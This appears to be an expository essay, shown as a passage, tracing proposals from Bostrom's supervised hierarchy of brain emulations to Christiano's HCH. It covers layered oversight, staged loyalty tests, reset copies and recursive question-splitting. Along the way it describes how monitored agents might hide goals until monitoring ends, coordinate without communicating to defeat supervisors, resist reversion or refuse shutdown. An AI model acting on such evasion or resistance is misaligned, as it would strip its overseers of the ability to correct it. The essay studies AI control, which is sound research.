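# From Supervised Hierarchies of Brain Emulations to HCH, Iterated Amplification and Factored Cognition

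## Emulations, composite agents and the problem of keeping values intact

Several proposals for controlling very capable artificial minds start with a mind that people already have reason to trust, usually a particular person's. Developers would copy that mind many times and organise the copies to do together what none could do alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described one such arrangement, made up of software copies of human brains, in *Superintelligence* (2014). Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), later proposed structures in which a trained model can replace the copied brain. The research organisation Ought then studied whether difficult thinking can be split up as these structures require.

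### What an emulation would be

A whole brain emulation would be software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. In the process Bostrom describes, technicians would preserve a brain after death, cut it into thin slices and image the slices with electron microscopes. Software would trace the neurons from slice to slice to map their network, and combine this map with mathematical models of how each type of neuron behaves. A sufficiently powerful computer would then run the result. If everything worked, the emulation would retain the person's memory and personality.

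The method's great attraction is that nobody would need to understand how human thought works. They would only need to understand the brain's basic components and measure how they connect. But an emulation could succeed only in part. Bostrom distinguishes a high-fidelity emulation, which has the original person's knowledge, skills and values, from a distorted one, which can do most of the same intellectual work but has some dispositions that are no longer human. He thinks the first emulations would probably fall short of high fidelity. A distorted emulation might be good enough for an employer who only wants the work done, but not for anyone who wants to build a larger system that relies on the person's good character.

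Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues found in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) that complete wiring diagrams exist only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly, and that emulation of mouse and human brains is still at the proof-of-concept stage. According to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), simulating the whole loop from sensation to movement through an intact wiring diagram remains a research problem even for the fly.

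### What software minds allow

An emulation would be a computer program, so its operators could copy it as often as their hardware allowed, and each copy would start with everything the original had learned. They could also run it faster than a human brain. Bostrom calculates that an emulation at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and that one at a million times human speed could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Its operators could pause and resume it, or restore it to an earlier saved state, which would erase whatever it had learned since then and undo any other changes in it.

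Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how saving emulations would change the organisation of work. An operator saves an emulation regularly and picks the saved state in which it performs best, when it is rested and interested. For each short task, the operator starts a copy from that state, lets it finish, deletes it and gives the computing power to a fresh copy. When a job needs more preparation, the emulation first learns the material, the operator saves it again, and copies of the new state each do one short piece of the job. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold, but it would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived minds and would require emulations that accept their own deletion. Christiano's proposals also divide a large job among many copies that each do a little, although he came to that pattern for safety rather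 than productivity.

Copying emulations from one saved state could also help operators judge whether to trust them, because the copies all begin with the same motives and loyalties. Operators could subject some copies to long psychological tests and staged temptations, inspect the running software directly, and apply what they learned to the others. Employers cannot do this with human staff. But the results would hold only for the state tested, and a copy's values could change as it has new experiences. Shulman therefore proposes running each copy for a limited time, then replacing it with a fresh one before its values have had much chance to drift.

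Copies of an emulation would not automatically share memories formed after the copying. Bostrom points out that swapping memories between minds requires a standard format for storing them, and he does not expect the first emulations to have one. Two copies that had spent a week on different tasks would have to tell each other in words what they had learned.

### Loading values and keeping them

Value loading is Bostrom's term for the problem of getting an artificial agent to have the goals its makers intend. He sets it out with the standard model of a rational agent. A utility function *U* gives every possible world *w* a number that represents how good that world is. For each action *a* open to it, the agent computes the expected utility

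EU(*a*) = Σ P(*w* | *a*) · *U*(*w*),

where P(*w* | *a*) is the probability of world *w* if the agent takes action *a*, and the sum runs over all possible worlds. The agent then takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose a programmer wants such an agent to promote human happiness. There are far too many possible worlds to score one at a time, so the programmer needs a general rule. But programming languages have no term for happiness, and a dictionary definition would only replace one undefined word with several others. The definition must eventually be written in terms of arithmetic and memory addresses, and nobody knows how to do that.

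Waiting until the machine can understand what people mean does not obviously help. An agent will usually achieve less of its current goal if someone gives it a new one, so it has a reason to resist the change. By the time it understands its makers' intentions, it may also be able to stop them from changing its goal. A simple agent, however, may be unable to represent a human value at all.

An emulation would avoid much of this because it would start with a person's values. Bostrom calls the strategy of increasing the abilities of a mind with acceptable motives "augmentation". The makers don't have to install values, but they do have to preserve the existing ones while changing the rest of the mind.

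There are several reasons to doubt that they could. Human motivation is a complicated and poorly understood product of evolution, and nobody has identified a separate part of the brain that holds a person's values, which engineers could leave alone while improving the rest. Drugs can already change what people want to a limited extent. Shulman expected that most experimental changes to an emulation would leave it impaired or mentally ill and that a few would make it more productive. Serious impairment is easy to notice, but it would be much harder to detect that an emulation that works better than before also cares slightly less about the people it works for, and its employer might not check. Shulman added that under strong competition, operators might feel forced to adopt alterations that raise an emulation's output even if these might change its values.

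Greater speed could change an emulation's character, even though it leaves the structure of the mind as it was and so might seem the safest improvement. By Bostrom's arithmetic, an emulation that runs a million times faster than a human could live through a thousand years in one working day, and no one has evidence about what a human character is like after that long.

Some changes of mind are welcome. A person who learns more will revise some of her opinions, and people who already trusted her may trust her more afterwards. Corruption here means only changes in goals or judgement that the makers would reject. Someone has to judge the altered mind to tell the two kinds of change apart, and that judge may well be less capable than the mind.

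### Groups as agents

One response is to leave each mind as it is and to draw the extra capability from numbers and organisation. Human beings have done this for a long time. No single engineer could build a space shuttle, but an organisation of engineers can, because they can divide the work into parts, do the parts side by side and check each of them separately. (Whether the same holds for problems that do not come apart so neatly is disputed.)

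A firm, a state or a group of emulations is a composite agent. Its parts, called subagents, are themselves agents, and for some purposes one can treat the whole as an agent with its own aims. Bostrom argues that those aims depend on how the subagents are organised as well as on what each of them wants. Under a strong dictatorship, a group may act as if its will were the dictator's, while the same people organised democratically may act on something closer to an average of what they all want. A group can even keep doing things that none of its members wants. Bostrom imagines a totalitarian state that every citizen hates but that survives because its institutions prevent the citizens from coordinating a revolt, and each would be worse off rebelling alone than playing their part.

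He uses the term "institution design" for attempts to shape what a composite agent aims at by choosing how its subagents are organised. He sees it mainly as an addition to augmentation. The makers would start with emulations whose motives are decent, and the institution would be an extra safeguard in case some of them went wrong.

The organisation of a group of copies of one person matters once the copies receive different tasks. If a thousand identical minds with identical information take a vote, the result should be much what any one of them would have decided alone, so it hardly matters whether they live under a dictator or a parliament. But suppose one copy works out which chemicals a factory should order, another how to ship them discreetly, and a third how to word the customs forms. If none of them learns that the factory makes a nerve agent, the group may do something that every member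 would have refused to do, even though each did its own job honestly. Organising the group therefore means deciding what each copy sees and whom it can ask, as well as who gives the orders. Bostrom also warns that making an organisation more capable can worsen its internal relations and its attitude towards outsiders.

### Imitation in place of emulation

All of this would be a long way off if it required human brain emulation. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines the hope that emulations could "scale trusted human cognition" in time to make developing advanced AI safer. Christiano's later proposals don't need emulations, because a model that has learned to predict what a person would say can substitute, more or less well, for a copy of that person.

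The usual name for this technique is imitation learning. In its simplest form, developers collect many examples of a situation *x* (a question, say, with whatever background the person had in front of her) and of the response *y* that she gave. The model assigns a probability p(*y* | *x*) to each possible response. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the quantity

−Σ log p(*y* | *x*),

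summed over all the examples, as small as possible. The sum is small when the model gave a high probability to what the person really said. To get an answer to a new question, the developers let the model draw a response from its own probabilities. If the person would say yes to some question seven times in ten, a perfect imitator would say yes seven times in ten as well, and it would make her mistakes as often as she does. The basic training of a language model follows the same principle, with the next piece of text as the response and the writing of very many people as the examples. Since the imitator is a program, its operators can also copy it, pause it and restart it from a fixed state.

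Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word emulation for a model that matches a system's outputs by reproducing their internal causes, and call a model that may match only the outputs a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which may write convincingly in the diarist's style and express the diarist's views. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would either recall the event or report that it had no such memory. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

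More data might narrow the gap. Bostrom summarises an early proposal of Christiano's in which researchers record gigabytes of measurements of one person's brain and behaviour. The simplest mathematical model that accounts for all the measurements might be an emulation of that person. Christiano needed this model only as a mathematical definition, since finding it would take an impossible amount of computation. The proposal therefore does not contradict the diary example, and it leaves open how much data a practical imitator would need.

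For many purposes, the imitator would need only to answer questions as the person would have, without having her childhood memories. This is a smaller demand, and developers can partly test whether it is met by comparing the imitator's answers with hers. But an imitator that is part of a large structure may receive questions that nobody ever asked her, and the training examples offer the least guidance on those.

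Even a perfect imitator would be only as capable as the person it imitates, apart from running faster and being easier to copy. Any further capability has to come from how the copies work together, and the proposals differ mainly in how they arrange this.

### Four proposals and one question

In 2014 Bostrom described a hierarchy of supervised emulations, in which each layer monitors a somewhat more capable one and humans keep final control. In 2016 Christiano defined HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which a person answers a question by consulting copies of herself, who can consult copies in the same way. In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei published a paper on iterated amplification, which trains a model to give the answers that a person reaches with help from many copies of an earlier model, then repeats the process with the new model. Also in 2018, Ought set out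 its research on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can divide hard thinking into small, mostly independent tasks.

Each proposal combines parts that people have some reason to trust into a whole that is meant to be far more capable than any of them. This raises the question of whether the whole would be trustworthy too.

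## Bostrom's hierarchy of supervised emulations

Bostrom describes his hierarchy in the twelfth chapter of *Superintelligence*, which compares methods of value loading. Just before describing it, he considers adjusting an emulation's motives directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs, but leaves open whether anyone could do this precisely enough. Experiments should be easier on software than on a living brain, but ethical objections could slow them. A project could therefore learn to make its emulations much cleverer before it learned to check or correct their goals. Institution design would give such a project another safeguard.

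Bostrom divides methods of control into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. He places institution design mostly under motivation selection, because layers of software agents that restrain one another affect the whole system's aims. Human control over the software supervisors counts as capability control. Since all of this happens inside one system, a single project could set it up without first reforming society.

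### Trying an enhancement on a few subagents

Suppose a project has a thousand emulations with decent motives and a modification that should improve their reasoning. In Bostrom's procedure, the project first modifies only a small group, say ten. A review panel of unmodified emulations then studies the ten, and the project extends the modification to the rest only if the panel concludes that it does not corrupt emulations. If the project modified all thousand at once, no unmodified emulation would remain to notice if something went wrong.

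If the panel finds corruption, the ten get no further enhancements and lose their part in important decisions. Bostrom also mentions deleting them, pausing them or restoring them to an earlier state. The project could readmit them once the system had advanced so far that they no longer threatened it.

Part of the protection comes from keeping the modified group small. The ten may have gained real abilities, but they make up one per cent of the population and hold no important posts. Bostrom hopes this would keep them from seizing power or spreading their corruption to the rest.

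The project then repeats the procedure with the next enhancement. After many rounds the population might be far more capable than any human, but the judges in each round would have been only slightly less capable than the minds they judged, so no one with ordinary human abilities would have had to assess a superintelligence.

How well this works depends on the panel's tests, which the panel can validate only on minds up to its own level. Bostrom therefore recommends small steps and long trials, though a project racing against less careful rivals might not feel able to take that long. He also worries about a flaw so slight that no single trial reveals it. He suggests guarding against this by keeping a panel of original, unmodified emulations at work through many rounds, with the power to revert an emulation that passed its first trial long ago. The makers would have most reason to trust the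 originals as judges, but with every round the originals would fall one step further behind the emulations they were judging.

### From trials to permanent monitoring

If a trial is temporary, an emulation as clever as a human can work out that it is being watched, hide a goal until the monitoring stops, and act on it afterwards. Bostrom would therefore prefer the monitoring to be permanent. He proposes a hierarchy in which subagents at each level of capability monitor those at a somewhat higher level. A project that held some emulations back at every round of enhancement would already have the emulations needed for this hierarchy, with one layer for each round.

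The most capable emulations in this hierarchy do the work and have the least authority. Slightly less capable ones watch them, even less capable ones watch those watchers, and the humans, who are slower and less intelligent than any of the emulations, have the final say. Bostrom compares the human in charge to "a demented king" with an incompetent court, which oversees a mediocre administration, which in turn governs a capable people. He also compares the human to the evolutionarily old parts of the brain, which keep the much cleverer neocortex busy finding food and mates.

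Bostrom concedes that history gives little reason to expect such an "inverse meritocracy" to last. If the humans concluded that most of their superintelligent subagents were corrupt and tried to undo many of the enhancements, the subagents would probably resist, and in a human society one would not expect the weaker side to win. He thinks the outcome is less certain in a society that runs as software, because its designers decide what each inhabitant can see and do.

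### What a supervisor could do

Supervisors would see and record everything their subordinates said or did. Subordinates could not see their supervisors and would hear only the instructions that the supervisors chose to pass on. At any moment a supervisor could reward or punish a subordinate, pause it, delete it or restore it to an earlier state.

Supervisors could also put a subordinate into a realistic simulation to see, for example, whether it joins a staged conspiracy or slacks off when nobody seems to be looking. Besides identifying disloyal subordinates, these tests would also deter disloyalty. Subordinates who knew about them could not tell a real invitation to conspire from a staged one, and anyone who accepted would risk deletion. Bostrom's imaginary state survives, even though all its citizens hate it, because they cannot coordinate a revolt. The hierarchy would deliberately create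 the same difficulty for subordinates.

Control over emulations could go further. A supervisor might listen to a subordinate's inner monologue or change its emotions directly, which no dictatorship has been able to do. Bostrom himself compares the result to a North Korean labour camp.

Each supervisor would have its own supervisor, with the same powers, to make sure it did its job. Bostrom thinks these advantages might keep the structure stable even if each level were somewhat less intelligent than the level it supervised. A few humans with root access (unrestricted administrative control of the computers) might then control a system containing many superintelligent agents.

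Bostrom leaves open how far down each supervisor would have to look. If a police agent neglects its workers, or has joined them, its supervisor will not learn this from its reports and may have to watch the workers too. When every supervisor has two direct subordinates, looking two levels down means watching six agents, and looking three levels down means watching fourteen, all of them more capable than the supervisor.

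### What the overseers would cost

Bostrom's example has one police agent for every two workers, one special-police agent for every two police agents, and so on upwards. With 1,024 workers, the numbers of overseers in successive layers are

512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 1,023.

The ten layers therefore contain one fewer overseer than there are workers. If an overseer needs as much computing power as a worker, supervision nearly doubles the computing power the system needs. The result is similar for a hierarchy of any size, because each layer of overseers has half as many agents as the layer below it.

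For other staffing ratios, let *N* be the number of workers and *r* the number of overseers for each agent in the layer below, with *r* less than 1. The total number of overseers stays below

*N*(*r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …) = *N* · *r* / (1 − *r*).

One overseer for every four subordinates adds at most a third to the cost, while two for every three can add 200 per cent. Bostrom notes that a project could raise the ratio for closer supervision or lower it to save money, and that the cost falls if the less intelligent overseers also need less computing power. For instance, if each overseer needs four fifths of the computing power of an agent in the layer below, one overseer for every two subordinates adds about 67 per cent instead of 100.

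The computing overhead could also be much higher. Suppose an overseer has to follow everything its two subordinates do, and following an hour of someone's work takes an hour. A police agent would then have to run twice as fast as a worker, a special-police agent four times as fast, and so on. Each layer would have half as many agents as the one below, but each agent would use twice the computing power, so every layer would use as much as all the workers combined. Ten layers would add about 1,000 per cent. Bostrom's limit of 100 per cent therefore requires that checking work be quicker than doing it, or that overseers look only at samples. Both are plausible for some kinds of work. A reader can often check a proof faster than its author found it, but someone who suspects a colleague of hiding something may have to read everything.

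In the example, the number of layers also depends on the size of the workforce. Halving 1,024 workers down to a single overseer gives ten layers, while twenty layers would take more than a million workers. Having many small steps in capability between the humans and the workers would therefore require either a huge workforce or layers that shrink more slowly, which means more overseers per worker.

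Building the system would also take time, because somebody has to develop and check the tools that supervisors need to monitor, test and revert their subordinates. A large project could do this alongside its work on the emulations, but a small one, or one in a close race, might not manage the extra work. Bostrom judges the whole arrangement feasible for a project without strong immediate competition.

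### Armstrong's chain of AIs

Bostrom cites two earlier papers on the supervisor's advantages. One is from 2007, by Stuart Armstrong, who later wrote with Bostrom about confining AI systems. Armstrong (2008) announced the paper on a mailing list in *Chaining God*, where he conceded that limited humans guiding a supremely intelligent machine seems ridiculous, but argued that it could be done. He proposed a chain of AIs between the humans and the most advanced AI, with each AI somewhat less intelligent than the one above it. At every step the chain would check whether the top AI was trustworthy. The humans could not understand the top AI, but they could understand one just beyond their own level, which could examine the next, and so on up the chain.

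Armstrong presented this in an Oxford seminar as a way to reduce the hard problem of making an AI friendly to the "somewhat easier" problem of trust. Nobody would have to write down the right values in advance. The top AI would work out what the world would be like under a particular moral system, and humans would decide whether they found that acceptable. Armstrong thought this suited human abilities, since people are very bad at foreseeing the consequences of certain decisions but good at judging consequences once they see them. He later became less comfortable with humans relying on AIs in this way. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), he argued that those who summarise and predict for a person can push them towards any decision.

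*AGI Chaining*, an online reference entry by TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair, lists what Armstrong would do when something goes wrong. If any AI in the chain is called untrustworthy, by itself or by another AI, the chain should collect diagnostic information and the makers should start over. They should also start over if the chain passes its checks but behaves badly. If the chain refuses to shut down and can enforce the refusal, they can only negotiate and hope. If the chain breaks without anyone noticing, humanity is probably doomed.

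Bostrom's hierarchy has the same basic structure as Armstrong's chain, but each layer, except perhaps those nearest the humans, has many members. If some turn out to be corrupt, the project can exclude or revert them and keep the rest, whereas Armstrong would rebuild the whole chain after finding a bad link. Bostrom also starts with emulations of people whose character others already know. The builders of Armstrong's chain must first create a trustworthy AI, which may be nearly as hard as the original problem.

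The chain is also slow. TerminalAwareness and colleagues note that each AI could improve on its predecessor only as far as the predecessor could still understand the result, and that every restart would have to begin with something humans can understand. Armstrong also doubted that the method would come close to the best possible future, because the AIs would learn only from the values people hold now, but he accepted this. He wanted an outcome that was very good and did not kill everyone, and he called the procedure "political" because the outcome would depend on what people decided along the way and how.

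### Shulman's reset copies

The other paper Bostrom cites, by Shulman, deals with emulations from the start. Its main subject is what Shulman calls a superorganism, a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. The superorganism's operators keep replacing the working copies with fresh ones from a tested state, so the emulations at work remain nearly the same as those that were tested.

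Shulman thought people who would accept such deletion might already exist. He pointed to a survey of philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer the view that the traveller dies. Someone who takes the first view might regard being deleted and replaced with last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might believe that deletion would kill them but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would want those copies to care about one another, so it would have reason to help strengthen the group's loyalty.

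Shulman expected competition to favour such groups whether or not anyone set out to build them. They would get more work out of the same computing power, and in an unregulated market they could outbid emulations that valued their own survival. They would also be formidable in war because they could accept losses that a society of ordinary individuals would consider catastrophic. If a surprise attack would destroy an enemy but also nine tenths of a superorganism's own population, the superorganism could treat the loss as an unusually large round of deletion and replacement.

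A government could also use this ability to keep order, by copying one tested state billions of times to staff its army, civil service and police, with perhaps one copy for every other resident. Shulman noted that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, but could just as well maintain a permanent tyranny. The copies' uniform and stable loyalty would make these institutions more reliable for whoever chose the original mind.

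Shulman imagined that two governments that distrust each other could police a treaty with joint inspection teams, whose members would be emulations copied from each side. The teams would run inside an openly published program that protects them from tampering, and every member could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would have to be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. The operators would also regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so a country could let them see its secrets without much fear that they would carry the knowledge home.

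In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that a workforce of short-lived copies gives up much of what makes workers useful. Copies adapt differently to different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. If the operators instead return to a single common state, they get a mind that does reasonably well on average but may do each job much worse than a specialist. It is also unclear whether a mind's values can stay fixed while the rest of it adapts. Finding and removing the differences that arise could be expensive.

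Hanson also thought that ordinary contracts and property rights would bring most of the gains Shulman wanted from shared values. Before being copied, an emulation could even agree to the terms of the copy's life, including that this life would end when the copy could no longer pay for its computing power. He granted that workers copied from one highly trained emulation would coordinate a little more easily, but he saw no reason to expect the same of a whole civilisation.

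In Bostrom's hierarchy, the objection about learning is more serious for the workers than for their overseers. Workers on a long research problem need to build on what they learned last month. An overseer can do much of its job with a fixed standard of judgement, and a project has good reason to keep that standard as it was when the overseer passed its tests. Frequent resets would make an overseer worse at recognising a scheme that unfolds over months, though written records might partly compensate. A hierarchy could therefore reset its overseers often and let its workers run for longer.

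### The case for the hierarchy

The design is appealing largely because each part has to achieve little on its own. The emulations start with human motives, so the institution does not have to create good values from nothing. The trials can miss some bad modifications because monitoring continues afterwards. The monitors can misjudge some cases because others supervise them and they can reverse many of their mistakes. A supervisor who promotes the wrong emulation can restore it to its state before the promotion, which a firm cannot do with an employee, and can learn from the failure by testing other copies.

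A revolt would also be much harder here than in any human society. Rebels have usually needed to meet in private, recruit people they trust and keep some of their plans from the authorities. In Bostrom's hierarchy they could have no private conversations and perhaps no private thoughts, and any recruit might be part of a test. They would also need to win before a supervisor paused them. The fact that capable people have historically seldom stayed for long under much less capable rulers is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems, because none of those rulers could pause their subjects.

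All of this assumes that the software enforces the rules. The buttons have to work, and subordinates must be unable to see through the one-way glass or alter the program that runs their supervisor. Emulations clever enough to need ten layers of oversight might be very good at finding flaws in computer systems, so the underlying system would have to be secure even if members of the hierarchy were dishonest.

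### Emulations or artificial subagents

Bostrom asks whether the same institution could consist of artificial agents that do not resemble humans, and he first thinks this would be harder. People have thousands of years of experience with human societies and still cannot predict when a revolution will break out or how it will end. It seems rash to expect them to do better with minds they have no experience with.

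In other ways, artificial agents might be easier to control. An artificial agent might have a much simpler structure than a human brain, and goals its makers had written down explicitly, so its behaviour under a given set of rules could be easier to predict. It might also start out with no power. Artificial agents, like emulations, can be copied exactly, which Bostrom thinks might change management as much as interchangeable parts changed manufacturing. Together with the supervisor's tools, these features might make it possible to build a system that is less likely to revolt than any made up of human beings.

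But artificial agents may also lack much of what makes people predictable. They may not feel fear, pride or remorse, or become attached to friends and family, and they have no involuntary body language to reveal a lie. They might accept extreme gambles that people would refuse. A supervisor can learn a good deal about an emulation by staging a temptation, because the supervisor knows what tempts people and how they behave when they are hiding something, but may not know what to stage for an alien mind.

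Bostrom also notes that a small change to an artificial agent's program might produce a large jump in its ability. This would undermine the staged procedure, which depends on keeping each jump small enough for the judges to follow. He adds that superintelligent agents might coordinate with little or no communication, each working out what the others would do in various circumstances. The one-way glass and the recorded conversations would then offer much less protection against a joint revolt. Exact copies of an emulation might coordinate this way to a lesser degree, since each would know very well how the others think.

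Bostrom finds it unclear how promising institution design is in general, and whether it would work better with human-like subagents or artificial ones.

### Bostrom's verdict

Bostrom argues that adding such an institution can make a system less safe, even though it adds checks, because its parts can fail in ways that a single agent without intelligent subagents cannot, such as through a coup. He adds in a note that power might corrupt the agents who rule the hierarchy, and the tools that let a loyal supervisor revert a rebel would also let a disloyal supervisor revert loyal agents. He nevertheless concludes that the approach is worth exploring further.

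In another note he considers whether an entirely artificial system could have some of the same benefits without containing separate agents. Before each decision, it might weigh several perspectives, none of which had the full set of mental abilities that an independent agent needs. This would avoid the danger of revolt by subagents, but he thinks it would be difficult to keep the most useful feature of the staged procedure. In that procedure, some minds adopt a change while others stay as they were, watch what happens, and undo the change if they would not have approved of the result beforehand. A system with only one mind has no separate, unchanged mind that can check the result.

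## HCH: a person consulting copies of herself

Bostrom's staged procedure alters some minds, so it needs others that stay unchanged. Christiano's designs instead rely entirely on how ordinary, unaltered copies share the work. He first used the idea in 2012 to define a goal for an AI, and in January 2016 he reduced it to a much simpler structure called HCH.

### Defining a goal by what a person would output

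Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for describing a process that would work out the right goal for an AI, so that its makers don't have to write the goal down themselves. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) defined such a process mathematically. He started with the measurement-based model of a particular person's brain that Bostrom summarises, and a description of an ideal computer with unlimited speed and memory. He imagined the person working at the computer for as long as she liked, then outputting a number between 0 and 1. The AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

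With such a computer she could run any number of copies of herself, emulate other people, or simulate a whole world like the Earth and look for colleagues there. Together they could spend thousands of years on moral philosophy. They could also work out what the AI was doing in the real world and output a high number only if they approved, which would give the AI a reason to do things they would approve of.

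Nobody has to run any of this. The descriptions of the brain and the computer determine which number the person would output, just as the definition of π determines its 10¹⁰⁰th digit, even though no one will probably ever calculate it. The AI needs only sensible beliefs about that number. People can be fairly sure, without simulating her, that a decent person would give a low number to an AI that tortures people. Christiano hoped that an AI that reasons as well as people do would reach the same conclusion. Its makers would therefore need good measurements of a brain, but not a machine that could run an emulation.

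A critic tested this hope by replacing the measurements with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the data but cannot in practice be used to recover it. An unlimited computer could still recover the measurements by trying every possibility, so the definition would still produce the same number. People who knew where the code came from would still expect torture to score badly, but an AI that had only the definition could not work this out. Christiano replied that the AI could borrow people's understanding of one another, or ask them. The critic doubted that an early AI could extract a usable model of a person even from the original measurements, and did not see what it could ask, since nobody knows how to define a word like "torture" formally.

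Other readers worried about what the AI would do before it found out what it wants. It might already see that more computing power would be useful, and it could do great harm in acquiring it. The imagined person also faces a daunting job, because she begins alone and has to build a society of copies that stays sane and keeps its values until the work is done.

Christiano claimed only that the construction was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution.

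### The definition of HCH

HCH also rests on a hypothetical person, but she doesn't have to found a society or think for a thousand years. In Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a reposting of the 2016 text, she has a machine that answers each question exactly as she would if she had the machine. She is therefore consulting a copy of herself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The name "Humans Consulting HCH" contains its own abbreviation because the definition is recursive.

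Written as a recursion, the definition starts from a person without help. Let H(*Q*) be her answer to question *Q* after a fixed time, say an hour, and let H(*Q*, *M*) be her answer after the same time if she can also put questions to a machine *M*. Then

HCH₀(*Q*) = H(*Q*),

HCHₙ₊₁(*Q*) = H(*Q*, HCHₙ).

In HCH₁ she has assistants who work alone, and in HCH₂ the assistants have assistants of their own. Christiano's original definition sets no limit on the number of levels. The time she spends waiting for answers doesn't count toward her hour, since otherwise all the work below her would have to fit into it.

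Richard Kennaway, commenting on the post, pointed out that if the person passes every question to the machine unchanged, so will each of her copies, and nobody will ever do any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, described a strategy that avoids this: the person answers any question she can and splits the others into smaller questions. For example, a mathematician who cannot prove a conjecture may see that it would follow from three lemmas (smaller results used as steps in a proof), so she asks for a proof of each. A copy who gets one of these lemmas may split it again, and so on until someone gets a statement she can prove directly. Copies in different branches don't know about one another, so they may prove the same lemma many times.

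Kennaway thought that even this would yield only the answer the person would have reached alone, though perhaps faster. But that answer would be very useful if she would need several lifetimes to reach it alone.

### A tree of 11,111 copies

Suppose the question is whether a coastal town should build a sea wall. Each copy can ask ten questions and work for an hour, and there are four levels below the first copy, which makes her HCH₄. The first copy asks how far the sea is likely to rise, what the wall would cost, how much flood damage it would prevent, and seven other things. The copy who gets the question about damage asks, among other things, how many buildings a bad flood would reach. That question goes to a copy who divides the town into ten districts and asks about each one. The copy who gets the harbour district divides it into ten streets and does the same. Copies at the lowest level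 cannot consult anyone. One of them receives a list of the houses in one street, with the height of each ground floor, and can count those below four metres without help.

If everyone asks all ten questions, the number of copies is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111.

Together they work 11,111 hours, which would take one person about five and a half years at 2,000 hours a year. If each copy asks her ten questions at once and all the copies run in parallel at human speed, the town has its answer in about five hours, because the longest chain from top to bottom has five people. If every question depends on the answer to the one before, the copies must work one after another, and the town waits 463 days.

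Nine tenths of the copies are at the bottom and work without help. The first copy learns what the other 11,110 find out only through ten answers. If she needs half her hour to choose her questions and write her conclusion, she has three minutes to read each answer.

A forum user called cousin_it asked Christiano what a larger tree could do if it had ten levels in total and each copy had one day and could ask ten questions. The tree would have 1,111,111,111 copies, who would together do about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that this might be roughly enough to get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, if the copies could also pass one another references to data instead of writing it out. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. Ought later ran experiments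 to examine whether people can divide hard questions in this way.

### When the definition has several solutions

A tree without a lowest level has nobody who answers first, so the definition of HCH becomes an equation. Christiano had studied this equation in an earlier essay, Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, named here for the site that hosts it. Let R(*J*) be the machine that answers every question as the person would if she could consult machine *J*. Her considered judgment is then a machine *J* for which

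*J* = R(*J*).

Such a *J* is a fixed point, because consulting it and thinking further does not change its answers. Christiano limits every question and answer to a file of at most one gigabyte, so there are finitely many of them, and a machine that answers partly at random can be described by a very long list of probabilities. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which concerns continuous functions from certain sets into themselves, then guarantees that at least one such *J* exists.

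The randomness is necessary. Suppose the person asks the machine a yes-or-no question and then gives the opposite answer. Neither "yes" nor "no" solves the equation, but if *p* is the probability of "yes", the equation is *p* = 1 − *p*, and the solution is one half. If she instead repeats the machine's answer, the equation is *p* = *p*, which every probability solves, so the definition does not determine what HCH would answer.

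Cousin_it raised this as an objection to HCH and suggested some unpleasant solutions. There might be a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving that same answer to every question. Or HCH might be firmly convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. Each copy would believe it because the copy she consulted did. Christiano's earlier essay describes a similar "virus" that makes each reader pass it on. He thought such an extreme outcome unlikely, partly because the person can answer some questions without the machine. But he expected the danger of strange answers to grow when copies search through huge numbers of possibilities or ask questions that lead back to themselves.

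He conceded cousin_it's main point, that a description of the person does not single out one HCH unless the questions are well-founded, meaning that every chain of subquestions ends. He wrote that if there is a bad solution, someone has to rule it out.

A limit on depth does part of that work. HCH₀ depends on nobody else, HCH₁ depends only on HCH₀, and so on upwards, so there is exactly one HCHₙ for every *n*. The person who always repeats the machine now gives her own unaided answer at every depth. A virus can no longer appear merely because every copy receives it from another, since some copy has to write it first. (If one does, it may still persuade everyone above her.)

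The choice of depth can still matter. If the person who contradicts the machine would say "yes" on her own, she says "no" at depth one, "yes" at depth two, and keeps alternating as the depth increases. But if a question's chains all end within six levels, adding more levels doesn't change the answer.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a different limit. The first copy receives a budget for the whole tree, decides how much of it each of her assistants may use, and gets back what they don't use. The chain can then run long for a hard subquestion and stop at once for an easy one.

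### Strong HCH

In the sea wall example, the copy at the bottom needs her list of houses. Under the basic definition, she can only get it as part of her question, so the first copy would have to pass on the register of every building in town within the hour she has for everything. Ought makes the same point with the task of sorting a list of a million items, which the person at the top could not even read.

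Pointers remove this limit. A pointer is a label, such as "list 1", that stands for some data. A copy can open it to see the data or pass it on unopened. In one of Ought's examples, a worker multiplying 351 by 5,019 asks another worker for 300 times 5,019. With pointers, the second worker would see a request to multiply number 1 by number 2, and could look up the two numbers or hand the labels to others. Similarly, the first copy in the sea-wall example could pass on the whole register under a label, and others could open only the parts they need.

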